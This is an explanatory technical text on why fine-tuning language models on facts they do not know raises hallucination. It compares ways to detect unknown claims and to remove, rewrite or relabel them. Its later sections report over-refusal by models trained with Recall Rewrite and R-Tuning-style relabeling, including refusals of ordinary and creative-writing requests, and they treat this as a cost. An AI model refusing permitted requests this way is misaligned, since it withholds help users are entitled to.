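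This is good evidence that unfamiliar claims in long answers reduce truthfulness, and the effect appeared after only three epochs. But some of the results do not fit a simple trade-off. Training on more LFRQA made the models both less truthful and less helpful. And the model trained on LIMA alone scored only 44.4 for truthfulness, but adding a tenth of LFRQA raised the score to 51.0, even though that data included specialist facts.

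Style may explain part of this. GPT-4o classified only 171 of LIMA's examples as purely requests for information, so the set doesn't contain many unknown facts, but it does contain many full, detailed answers. A model that learns to write biographies in that much detail will go beyond the few facts it is sure of, and a smaller percentage of its claims will be true even if it has forgotten nothing. Removing uncertain claims from LFRQA probably changed the style of the answers as well as the facts in them.

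According to Wu and colleagues, *Long Is More for Alignment* (Hao Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning for helpfulness did not reduce performance on benchmarks of factual knowledge. This result is more reassuring, but the two findings are compatible, because a model that still remembers its facts can do well on such benchmarks and also fill a biography with guesses.

### Adding the student's knowledge to the score

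*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOVA, a method that scores familiarity separately from quality. NOVA first samples ten answers to each training prompt from the base model.

The first measurement is how much these ten answers vary. NOVA takes the model's internal representation of each answer, a long list of numbers, and calculates how widely the ten lists are spread:

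F_ins = ½ Σ ln λᵢ + constant

Each λᵢ is the variance of the answers in one direction (an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). If the student gives nearly the same answer every time, F_ins is low.

The second measurement is whether the student's answers agree with the target. A separate language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then finds the group that best matches the target answer:

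F_res = (number of answers in the matching group) / 10

If Student A answers "Punta Gorda" eight times out of ten, F_res is 0.8. If Student B names Belmopan five times, Belize City three times and other places twice, none of its answers match the target and F_res is close to 0. Familiarity is F_res divided by F_ins, so it is high when the student is consistent and agrees with the target.

The quality score comes from a small model that Si and colleagues trained on 3,751 Alpaca examples revised by language experts. The model predicts how much an expert would change an example. NOVA ranks all the examples by familiarity and by quality, averages the two ranks, and keeps the examples with the best averages.

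Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 5% of a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, and tested what happened when they left out one part of the score. MT-Bench, the measure of instruction-following in the last column, is a set of 80 varied questions that GPT-4 grades:

| Training examples | FActScore on biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by quality alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |
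| Best 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Best 5% by both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting examples by quality alone raised the score for biographies by less than 2 points. Selecting the same number by both quality and familiarity raised it another 6.8 points and barely lowered the MT-Bench score. Selecting by familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies but a much worse assistant. With Llama 3 70B, NOVA's selection raised the score for biographies from 53.7 to 60.9.

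The example ranked highest for familiarity helps explain the poor MT-Bench result. It asks for the opposite of "assured", and the answer is "Doubtful". Training only on prompts with one obvious answer teaches a student little about writing longer answers. The lowest-ranked example asks for five songs for a summer party. A student may know hundreds of suitable songs and still never pick the target's five, so low familiarity can mean that the student lacks a fact or only that the question has many good answers.

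The combined score has some of the same bias. Its highest-ranked example converts a short piece of Python data to another format, which requires no facts about the world, and its lowest-ranked example gives general advice on impressing a customer. Averaging the ranks also lets quality compensate for missing knowledge. An example that ranks first for quality and 4,001st for familiarity ties with one that ranks 2,001st for both. A developer who wants to keep unknown facts out of the training set would need to set a minimum level of familiarity as well as average the ranks.

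### Small subsets chosen for quality

Si and colleagues' results also contain evidence in favor of quality scores. They compared NOVA with three other ways of selecting data: IFD, CaR, which combines quality with variety, and Nuggets, which looks for examples that help the model with other tasks when placed in its prompt. Training Llama 3 8B on all of the original Alpaca data gave a FActScore of 42.4 on biographies. Nearly all the subsets did better:

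| Selection method | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 48.1 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| CaR | 47.9 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
| Nuggets | 48.2 | 45.8 | 44.3 |
| NOVA | 50.3 | 46.8 | 45.9 |

At 5%, IFD came within about 2 points of NOVA, although IFD's selection rule should favor answers the student does not know. The IFD model answered every request and made about 21 claims per biography, compared with 17 for the model trained on everything, so it did not achieve this by refusing or writing less.

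However, a 5% subset has fewer examples of every kind. Suppose 20% of Alpaca's answers contained an unknown fact and selecting by quality score doubled that share to 40%. The subset would still have only about 1,040 such answers, compared with about 10,400 in the full set. The student would also train for far fewer steps, and Ye and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data tended to make models worse even when the facts were familiar. The gains in the table shrink as the subsets grow, including for NOVA, as we would expect if much of the benefit came from training on less data.

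A random 5% of the data would show how much, but Si and colleagues did not test one. Chen and colleagues compared their selection with a random one of the same size on the MMLU exam questions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9% after training on 9,000 random examples, 38.8% on the 9,000 with high scores for accuracy, and 40.9% on all 52,000. Selecting by quality score therefore helped at a fixed size, perhaps because it removed false answers, but using all the data gave the best result on this test. Multiple-choice questions reveal little about guessing in long answers, so we cannot infer how a random subset would have affected the biographies.

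The most useful comparison is among subsets of the same size. On the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, the 5% subsets produced these results:

| Selection method | FActScore on biographies | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| IFD | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| CaR | 46.9 | 41.1 |
| Nuggets | 47.2 | 42.3 |
| NOVA | 50.5 | 33.8 |

The number of examples cannot explain NOVA's lead of more than 3 points. Shorter biographies might explain some of it, since they can leave out the details the model is most likely to get wrong. But on the original Alpaca data, the model trained on CaR's selection wrote slightly shorter biographies than the one trained on NOVA's (16.2 claims versus 17.9) and was still 2.4 points less accurate.

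## Measuring which claims in a long answer the student knows

NOVA gives a whole answer a single familiarity score, but a developer who wants to keep the useful parts of a long answer needs to judge each claim separately. To do this, the developer splits the answer into atomic claims, sets aside those that require no stored knowledge, tests the rest on the base model, and chooses a threshold that separates known claims from unknown ones.

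### Splitting the answer and setting claims aside

Becker and colleagues give GPT-5 mini a prompt and its target answer. They ask it to imagine a student with common sense but no specialist knowledge, and to list everything this student would have to learn to write an equivalent answer, including unstated background facts and conventions. Each item has to make sense on its own. FActScore's prompt for splitting text into claims, which its developers designed for biographies, often fails at this on other kinds of answer. It produces claims such as "He has appeared in numerous films", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is.

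The Open Assistant answers yielded 64,301 claims, an average of 18.5 per answer. Becker and colleagues set aside the 38% that expressed opinions, concerned only the context or followed from general reasoning. Facts that the prompt supplies need no test either, since a student asked to summarize a pasted article can take the facts from it.

Wu and colleagues exclude material earlier and more crudely. They use GPT-4o to label each prompt by purpose, then test only the examples whose prompts purely seek information. This takes less work but leaves the facts in essays and advice untested.

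### Claim-conditioned probability

The base model's token probabilities are an imperfect test of which claims it knows. An unknown fact usually gets a low probability, but a word can also be improbable for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about which claim to make next, how to word it, and the fact itself. It uses claim-conditioned probability, which is designed to measure only uncertainty about the fact.

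Wu and colleagues apply it to training answers. The base model reads the answer, and at each token they record the most probable alternatives. A second model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares each alternative with the original. The value for a token is then

(probability of alternatives that agree with the original) / (probability of alternatives that agree or contradict)

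Alternatives that do neither drop out. Suppose a target answer about Toledo District contains the sentence "Its capital is Punta Gorda", and the two students give these (invented) probabilities after "Its capital is":

| Next word | Relation to the original | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punta | Agrees | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| Belmopan | Contradicts | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belize (City) | Contradicts | 0.01 | 0.10 |
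| a (small port) | Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Student A gives "Punta" a probability of only 0.60, mostly because it might describe the town before naming it. The token's value is 0.60 / 0.64 = 0.94 for Student A and 0.002 / 0.602 = 0.003 for Student B. To score a claim, Wu and colleagues multiply the values of its tokens and subtract the product from 1, so a high score means high uncertainty. If the other tokens add no uncertainty, the claim scores 0.06 for Student A and 0.997 for Student B.

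Wu and colleagues treat the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the training set as unknown. This method ranks the claims but cannot measure how many the student knows, because it labels a quarter of them unknown regardless of how much the student knows. To compare two students, a developer needs a fixed uncertainty cut-off, ideally one set using facts that another test has already labeled as known or unknown.

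The ranking is also rough. Wu and colleagues tested how well the score separated true from false claims in their fine-tuned models' answers. With the best possible threshold, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false claims) was only about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of the trouble may be that the student processes the claim within an answer it did not write. If the first sentence names Punta Gorda as the capital and the last sentence repeats it, the student can copy the name, and the repeated claim will look known. Long claims can look less known than they are, because the values of their tokens are multiplied together. Ten tokens with a value of 0.97 each give a product of 0.74, or an uncertainty of 0.26, even though the student is fairly confident in each token.

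### Recall probing

Becker and colleagues' own method, recall probing, questions the base model instead. For each claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that a reader could understand without seeing the original answer. The base model sees a few solved examples and answers each question twice, with some randomness. GPT-5 mini then compares each of the ten answers with the claim. An answer supports the claim if it states every part of it, and contradicts the claim if it conflicts with any part. A vague or incomplete answer counts as unrelated.

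A question is supporting if at least one of its two answers supports the claim, and contradicting if at least one contradicts it. The same question can be both. The claim counts as known if

supporting questions ≥ 2 and contradicting questions ≤ 2

Suppose a user asks what Toledo District in Belize is like, and the target answer is: "Toledo is the southernmost district of Belize, and its capital is Punta Gorda. Farmers there grow cacao. Boats run from Punta Gorda to Puerto Barrios in Guatemala, and the Maya built the nearby city of Lubaantun. It is a lovely place for a quiet holiday."

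The last sentence is an opinion, and the prompt already says that Toledo is in Belize. That leaves five claims to test on Student B, with these invented results:

| Claim | Supporting questions | Contradicting questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo is the southernmost district of Belize | 5 | 0 | Known |
| The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda | 0 | 5 | Unknown |
| Farmers in Toledo District grow cacao | 2 | 2 | Known |
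| Boats run from Punta Gorda to Puerto Barrios | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| The Maya built Lubaantun | 1 | 2 | Unknown |

The cacao claim barely passes. Student B answers "cacao" twice to one question, "cacao" and "rice" to another, and "rice" and "various crops" to a third. Its answers to the other two questions are too vague to count. If any of those answers had been "rice", the claim would have failed, even though farmers in Toledo also grow rice.

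One of the five questions for the Lubaantun claim, "Which civilization built the Maya city of Lubaantun?", contains its own answer, so Student B can answer it without knowing anything about the place. Student B names the Khmer in two of its other answers and says only "an ancient people" in the rest. The claim fails because one supporting question is not enough, but it would have passed if two questions had contained the answer.

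Becker and colleagues chose the thresholds with these two faults in mind. They tolerate some contradictions because an open question can have several right answers, and they require two supporting questions because a single one may leak. They also tried other thresholds on the same claims and the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Requirement for "known" | Share of tested claims that pass |
|---|---|
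| 2 supporting questions, no limit on contradictions | 84.7% |
| 1 supporting question, at most 2 contradicting | 83.2% |
| 2 supporting questions, at most 2 contradicting (the default) | 79.4% |
| 2 supporting questions, none contradicting | 62.3% |
| 3 questions with both answers supporting, at most 2 contradicting | 53.6% |

The share of unknown claims in this data set is therefore anywhere from 15% to 46%, depending on the rule.

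### Partial knowledge

The default rule looks lenient, but the limit on contradictions makes it fairly strict. Suppose a student answers correctly with probability p each time, independently, and every wrong answer contradicts the claim. At least three of the five questions must then get two correct answers, which gives these chances of passing:

| Chance that each answer is correct | Chance that the claim passes |
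|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% |

So the dividing line lies at about 70%, and for a claim near it the verdict is close to a coin toss. (Two answers to the same question will usually resemble each other, so the real figures will differ.)

Many facts are in this middle range. When Kaplan and colleagues sorted their facts with SliCK, using 20 sets of solved examples instead of ten, 46.6% were HighlyKnown, 15.8% were Unknown, and the model got the remaining 38% right only some of the time. These facts deserve care, since MaybeKnown facts made the best training data in the original SliCK experiments. It makes sense to store the counts of supporting and contradicting answers with the verdict, so that a developer can later move the threshold without questioning the model again.

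### Lucky guesses

Tests differ in how easily a student can pass them by guessing. In the example of the 400 painters, a hundred come from each of four towns. If the student names a town at random for each answer, it has a 25% chance of being right each time, and about 0.2% of the birthplaces would pass recall probing. Without the limit on contradictions, 72% would pass. SliCK needs only one correct answer in 170, so it would count almost every birthplace as known.

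Recall probing is less reliable when the student always makes the same guess. If the student answers "Dangriga" for every painter, all hundred painters from Dangriga pass with perfect scores. A developer can catch this by asking the same question about other people and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Inside-Out*, a study of facts that models store but fail to produce, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by asking only about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They left out professions, countries and capitals, where a model can do reasonably well by naming a common answer. Someone testing an existing training set has to work with whatever claims it contains, including any that are easy to guess.

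### Sensitivity to wording

One Open Assistant answer states that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Qwen3-4B-Base gave the right year in nine of its ten answers, but it named the wrong city on three of the questions, so the claim failed. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed because its questions mentioned Kraków.

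Such cases are a minority. Of the 8,199 claims that failed, 4.8% had support from at least six of the ten answers. Overly strict comparison also causes errors. For about 19% of the failed claims, no answer contradicted the claim, but too few supported it. One claim defined a "large language model", and most of the answers did not count as support because they said "language model" without "large".

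Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared questions that closely followed a source text with more natural versions and found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests covering 13 models. This is consistent with the Warsaw example, because rewording can change the verdicts on individual facts in both directions while the average stays the same. Calderon and colleagues had also discarded ambiguous questions, which an automatic pipeline for training data may let through.

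The direction of a question mattered more. A model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first concert and still fail to name the band that played its first concert at that club. Among facts that GPT-5 had stored (by a test described below), it correctly answered 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the source text and 74% of those that reversed it. A target answer states a fact in one direction, so questions in that direction are the more relevant test.

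### False beliefs

A student can also be consistently wrong. One training answer contains the correct claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3-4B-Base gave 27% in all ten of its answers, apparently substituting dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall probing correctly labels the claim unknown, but a test that measured only how much the student's answers vary would have missed the error.

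The opposite case, in which the student shares an error in the training answer, is more dangerous. If the answer wrongly named Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District, Student B would agree every time, and the claim would pass both this test and claim-conditioned probability. Both compare the student only with the target answer, so the developer still has to check the facts separately.

### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

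Any test based on sampling can miss a fact that the student produces only rarely. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that 170 independent answers are all wrong is

0.99¹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.18

SliCK would therefore label such a fact unknown about 18% of the time. The true figure is nearer 20%, because the model generates ten of the answers by always choosing the most probable token, which would almost never produce such an unlikely answer. Taking more samples solves this problem, but the model hardly ever produces some of the facts it has stored, however often it is asked.

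*Inside-Out* looked for such facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. Some methods used only the model's output probabilities. Another was a simple classifier trained to predict, from the model's internal representations, whether an answer was correct.

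The classifier ranked answers better than the output probabilities did for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer to the candidates, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer for about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions.

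For example, Gemma gave a probability of 0.76 to BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles a BMW engine's. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but the classifier ranked that answer first. Chance may explain some of these results, since a true answer can easily rank first when the model has produced only a handful of wrong ones, but it is unlikely to explain the consistent advantage across all the models.

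Calderon and colleagues studied the same gap in much larger models, using only their outputs. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article up to that point. They counted it as known if the model also answered four questions about it, two in each direction. In both cases, most of eight sampled answers had to be correct.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of those from the least-read pages and 84.6% of those from the most-read pages.

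These figures probably overstate the gap that matters for a training set, because the test of knowledge includes reverse questions and the preceding text may help a model guess a fact it never stored. Smaller models also store fewer facts. Gemma 3, a family of open models, failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

Models can recall some of the missing facts if they reason before answering. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Even with 100 attempts per question, the models found some correct answers only with reasoning on. The largest gain was for Qwen3-32B on a set of difficult factual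 questions, where reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer.

Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately, but the right one after listing the earlier kings.

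The prompt can affect how much a model recalls, even if the model already reasons. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step improved its recall by just over 1% on two sets of factual questions.

"Unknown" can therefore mean that the model lacks a fact or that it cannot recall the fact under the conditions of the test. The test is most useful when its conditions match those in which the fine-tuned model will have to answer. If the model will answer immediately, the developer should test it without reasoning, because it would in practice have to guess any fact that it can recall only after long reasoning.

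In a long answer, the student writes each claim after several sentences on the same subject. Those sentences may help it recall a fact that it could not produce in reply to an isolated question, so recall probing may reject claims that the student could have produced in context. Claim-conditioned probability tests each claim in context, but that context is the writer's text and may include facts that the student would never have written. An intermediate test would give the student only the claims that have already passed as context.

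It is also unclear whether training on a fact the student has stored but cannot recall does as much harm as training on a missing one. It might help the student recall the fact, or it might teach the student to guess, as training on a missing fact would. None of these studies of recall fine-tuned a model on both kinds of fact to compare the effects.

### Costs, and why each base model needs its own labels

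The methods differ greatly in how much they ask of the student:

| Method | Answers the student must write | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | None | Comparing alternatives at each token |
| Recall probing | 10 per claim | Writing 5 questions and judging 10 answers |
| Calderon and colleagues | 160 per fact, half with reasoning | Judging every answer |
| SliCK | 170 per question | Matching text automatically |
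| *Inside-Out* | About 1,000 per question | Judging every answer and training a classifier |

Becker and colleagues paid $43.98 to use GPT-5 mini on 3,468 Open Assistant examples, or about 0.11 cents for each of the 39,853 claims they tested. This includes $3.44 for rewriting the answers afterward but not the cost of running the student, which wrote nearly 400,000 short replies. Calderon and colleagues spent about $500 per frontier model, or 23 cents per fact, but this covers more questions and includes the cost of running the frontier model.

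At Becker and colleagues' rate, a training set of a million similar answers would cost about $12,700 to test. A developer can first test a random sample of 300 answers, which would cost about $4, to see whether the problem is large enough to justify testing the full set.

The labels apply only to the base model that answered the questions. Becker and colleagues ran the same claims through OLMo 3 7B, a model from another developer, and 80.7% counted as known, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base. These similar totals don't show that the two models know the same claims. Even models in one family can differ widely. Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of Calderon and colleagues' facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. If a developer used the small model's labels for the large one, they would be wrong for at least 62% of the facts. Further pre-training can also change what a model knows,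 so a new version of the same base model needs new labels.

Much of this work can be reused for a new student, because the claims and questions depend only on the training answers. Writing them cost $29.62 of the $43.98. The developer still has to collect the new student's replies and pay for the judging, which cost $10.92. Becker and colleagues have published their claims, questions and replies, so anyone using the same Open Assistant data can start with those.

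## Removing, rewriting or relabeling what the student does not know

After testing the claims in a training answer, a developer has to decide what to do about the unknown ones. Take the answer about Toledo District again. Student B knows that Toledo is the southernmost district of Belize and that farmers there grow cacao, but does not know the capital, the boats to Guatemala or who built Lubaantun. There are five main options, and each gives Student B a different target answer:

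| Option | Student B's new target answer | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the example | None | Short answers that consist of one unknown fact |
| Cut the unknown claims | "Toledo is the southernmost district of Belize. Farmers there grow cacao. It is a lovely place for a quiet holiday." | Long answers that are still useful without those claims |
| Use the student's own answer | "Toledo is the southernmost district of Belize. Its capital is Belmopan, and farmers there grow cacao." | Students whose own answers are mostly right |
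| Relabel the example | "I don't know." | Questions that ask for the unknown fact itself |
| Keep the answer and mark the doubt | The original answer, then a note that the capital, the boats and the builders are uncertain | Users who want the detail and can check it |

Dropping examples is the simplest option, and it prevented most of the late decline in the experiments on short answers. It works badly for long answers, because the average Open Assistant answer contains 2.4 claims that Qwen3-4B-Base did not know. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that the dropped examples could have taught the student when to abstain.

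### Relabeling short answers

Gekhman and colleagues tested relabeling on their training set of half Known and half Unknown questions. They replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know" and trained PaLM 2-S as before. Accuracy on the questions that the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model now answered only 58.7% of the test. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all questions that it got right:

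| Target for Unknown questions | Training | Questions answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best epoch | 100% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | Best epoch | 58.7% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| True answer | 50 epochs | 100% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 55.6% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

At the best epoch, relabeling lowered the share of right answers by 6.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 34.6 points. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, so relabeling is a bad choice for a trivia game with no penalty for guessing.

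The terms of the trade depend heavily on the test of knowledge. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used a much cruder test than SliCK. They asked the base model each question once and counted the fact as unknown if the answer was wrong. In one version of their method, they then replaced the unknown answers with phrases such as "It is not known." These are the results for LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, when the test covered the same topics as the training set:

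| Target for unknown questions | Questions answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 100% | 63.7% | 36.3% |
| Expression of ignorance | 44.1% | 37.9% | 6.2% |

Here relabeling reduced wrong answers by 30.1 percentage points, but it also reduced right answers by 25.8 points. The base model got only 37.8% of these test questions right when asked once, compared with 63.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that improvement may come from learning which answers are common for each type of question. But judging the model's knowledge by a single attempt probably also marked as unknown many facts that it could produce with a little training, and that relabeling then taught it to withhold. The model trained on relabeled data answered only 28% of the questions on topics absent from training.

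Later work on abstention reports similar problems. *KARL* (2026) reports that R-Tuning and two related methods made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstain more but significantly reduced their accuracy. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this kind of training can leave a model either too cautious or too ready to answer.

A developer who relabels short answers should use a lenient test, such as SliCK's, which counts a fact as known if the student answers correctly once in 170 attempts, and relabel only the facts that the student almost never produces. Facts that the student recalls some of the time can keep their true answers. They were the most useful training examples in the SliCK experiments, and a student that learns to say "I don't know" to them will needlessly lose right answers.

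### FLAME: using the student's own answers

If the trouble comes from a writer who knows more than the student, one remedy is to let the student write the answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested this idea in a small study on biographies. They had Llama 2 7B write one set of training biographies from memory and another with retrieved documents in view. The biographies written with documents were much more accurate, with a FActScore of 55.4 compared with 39.1. Yet the model fine-tuned on them scored lower (35.7) than the model fine-tuned on the biographies written from memory (37.9).

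That difference is small for a test of 183 people, but a second comparison, using direct preference optimization (DPO), produced a much larger one. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The score fell to 23.5 when the model wrote the preferred biographies with documents and the others without them. It rose to 41.6 when the model wrote both from memory and FActScore was used to choose the preferred one.

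The full method has to deal with ordinary prompts as well, many of which don't call for facts. FLAME's supervised stage works as follows:

1. A language model decides whether each prompt needs a factual answer. Prompts that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon, keep their human answers.
2. For each factual prompt, the developer finds the five most similar prompts in the training set and shows them to the base model with their human answers.
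3. The base model writes ten answers to the prompt, and these replace the human answer.

Lin and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 70B with 3,200 Open Assistant examples. They measured helpfulness by having GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of the model trained on human answers:

| Training answers | FActScore on biographies | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Win rate |
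|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 50.0% |
| The model's own | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.1% |
| FLAME: its own for factual prompts, human for the rest | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME removed about a quarter of the false claims with almost no loss of true ones or helpfulness. It recovered only part of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, since the base model, shown five sample biographies, scored 53.1. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. The score rose from 38.6 to 41.4 on a set of 241 other factual prompts and stayed about the same on a third set (54.4 with human answers, 54.2 with FLAME).

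Becker and colleagues repeated FLAME's supervised stage on Qwen3-4B-Base and found no gain. FActScore on biographies was 34.1 after standard SFT and 33.4 after FLAME. They used a different classifier and a different tool for finding similar prompts, but the most likely reason their result differs is the smaller student. A model with 4 billion parameters has learned far fewer facts than one with 70 billion, so more of what it writes about unfamiliar subjects is wrong, and FLAME does not filter what it writes.

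The distinction between forgetting and guessing may also help explain the result. The student's own answers contain little to which it assigns low probability, so training on them should hardly disturb its stored facts. But they do include guesses, because a base model prompted with five confident human answers will guess a capital for Toledo District in the same confident style. FLAME then trains it to keep doing so. Most of the errors in a small model's biographies probably come from guessing, which FLAME does nothing to discourage.

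### Evidence Rewrite: checking the student's answers

Becker and colleagues tried to fix FLAME by fact-checking what the student writes. Their method, Evidence Rewrite, also leaves prompts alone if they don't call for knowledge. For other prompts, the base model writes an answer and then expands it, a step they call brainstorming. GPT-4o mini splits the longer answer into claims, compares each claim with the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, and discards the claims the passages don't support. It then writes a new answer from the remaining claims, or a refusal if too little remains.

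For Student B, this would remove the false claim about Belmopan. It would also leave out Punta Gorda, which Student B never mentioned. The brainstorming step exists because checking shortens the answers. In the experiment, the model fine-tuned without this step produced about a third fewer supported claims in its biographies, and 37.8% of its claims were supported, compared with 42.3% with the step.

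The check confirms that a claim is true, but the student may have only guessed it. If a student guesses the birthplaces of the 400 Belizean painters, about 100 guesses will be right by luck. Evidence Rewrite would keep those, and so train the student to state birthplaces it had only guessed. Asking the student several times would expose most of these guesses, but Evidence Rewrite uses only one answer.

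### UNIT-cut and Recall Rewrite: editing the original answer

Both remaining methods start from the original answer, so they can keep facts that the student knows but would not have included in its own answer. They differ mainly in how they select the claims to remove.

Wu and colleagues used UNIT-cut to make the second version of LFRQA. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, the developer removes the most uncertain quarter, as measured by claim-conditioned probability, and GPT-4o joins the rest into a new answer. The method does not account for knowledge that the answer relies on but does not state.

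Recall Rewrite, by Becker and colleagues, uses the results of recall probing. GPT-5 mini receives the prompt, the original answer and the verdicts, and removes everything that states or implies an unknown claim. For example, Student B's answer could not mention "the Maya ruins at Lubaantun" in passing, because the phrase implies that the Maya built them. GPT-5 mini keeps opinions and other material that requires no stored knowledge, as well as the original's structure and style. If too little remains to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal.

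For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed only 13% of all claims in the Open Assistant data, and the average answer that was not a refusal shrank from 18.5 claims to 16.5. GPT-5 mini turned 302 of the 3,467 answers into refusals. Even in those 302, the student knew 61% of the claims that required knowledge, compared with 82% in the others. Presumably the claims it did not know were often the ones the user had asked for.

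### The comparison on Qwen 3 4B

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on each version of the data for five epochs with the same settings, then asked each model for 500 biographies. The table adds an estimate of the number of false claims, calculated from the number of supported claims and their share of the total:

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (estimate) | Share supported | FActScore |
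|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Refusals inflate Recall Rewrite's FActScore, so the counts of true and false claims are more informative. Compared with standard SFT, Recall Rewrite reduced false claims by nearly four fifths and true claims by half, while UNIT-cut reduced false claims by about a third and true claims hardly at all. A developer who wants an assistant that rarely misleads would prefer Recall Rewrite, and one who wants full answers with fewer errors would prefer UNIT-cut.

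The 248 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model did write contain about 10 true claims and 8 false ones each, compared with 10 true and 18 false after standard SFT. Some of this improvement comes from the model refusing mostly where the standard model had made up claims, which left it with people who were easier to write about on average.

The ranking was similar on WildHalu, a test with questions on 500 people, places and other things, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page. Evidence supported 76.6% of the claims after standard SFT, 73.0% after FLAME, 80.1% after Evidence Rewrite, 81.2% after UNIT-cut and 84.2% after Recall Rewrite. The differences were smaller because the standard model already did fairly well.

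Recall Rewrite also worked on a second student, OLMo 3 7B. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

The Recall Rewrite model refused more questions that it should have answered than the standard SFT model did. One test in the study mixes ordinary questions with an equal number about things that do not exist. The Recall Rewrite model refused 79% of the questions about nonexistent things, compared with 51% for the standard SFT model. But the published precision and recall imply that it also refused about 47% of the ordinary questions, compared with 24%. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average over four general benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, was 68.9, less than a point below standard SFT.

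Some of these mistakes may begin in the training data, where Becker and colleagues also found unnecessary refusals. This data set had only 302 refusals, so one person could read them all in a day and restore any answer that should not have been replaced.

### How much the refusals contribute

A further experiment shows how strongly the number of refusals in the training data affects the outcome. Becker and colleagues fixed it at 100 and varied how strictly recall probing decided that a claim was known:

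| Requirement for a known claim | Refusals in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (2 supporting questions, at most 2 contradicting) | 302 | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Default | 100 | 66 | 2,989 | 43.9% |
| 2 supporting questions, no limit on contradictions | 100 | 38 | 3,870 | 43.2% |
| 2 supporting questions, none contradicting | 100 | 40 | 2,802 | 49.3% |
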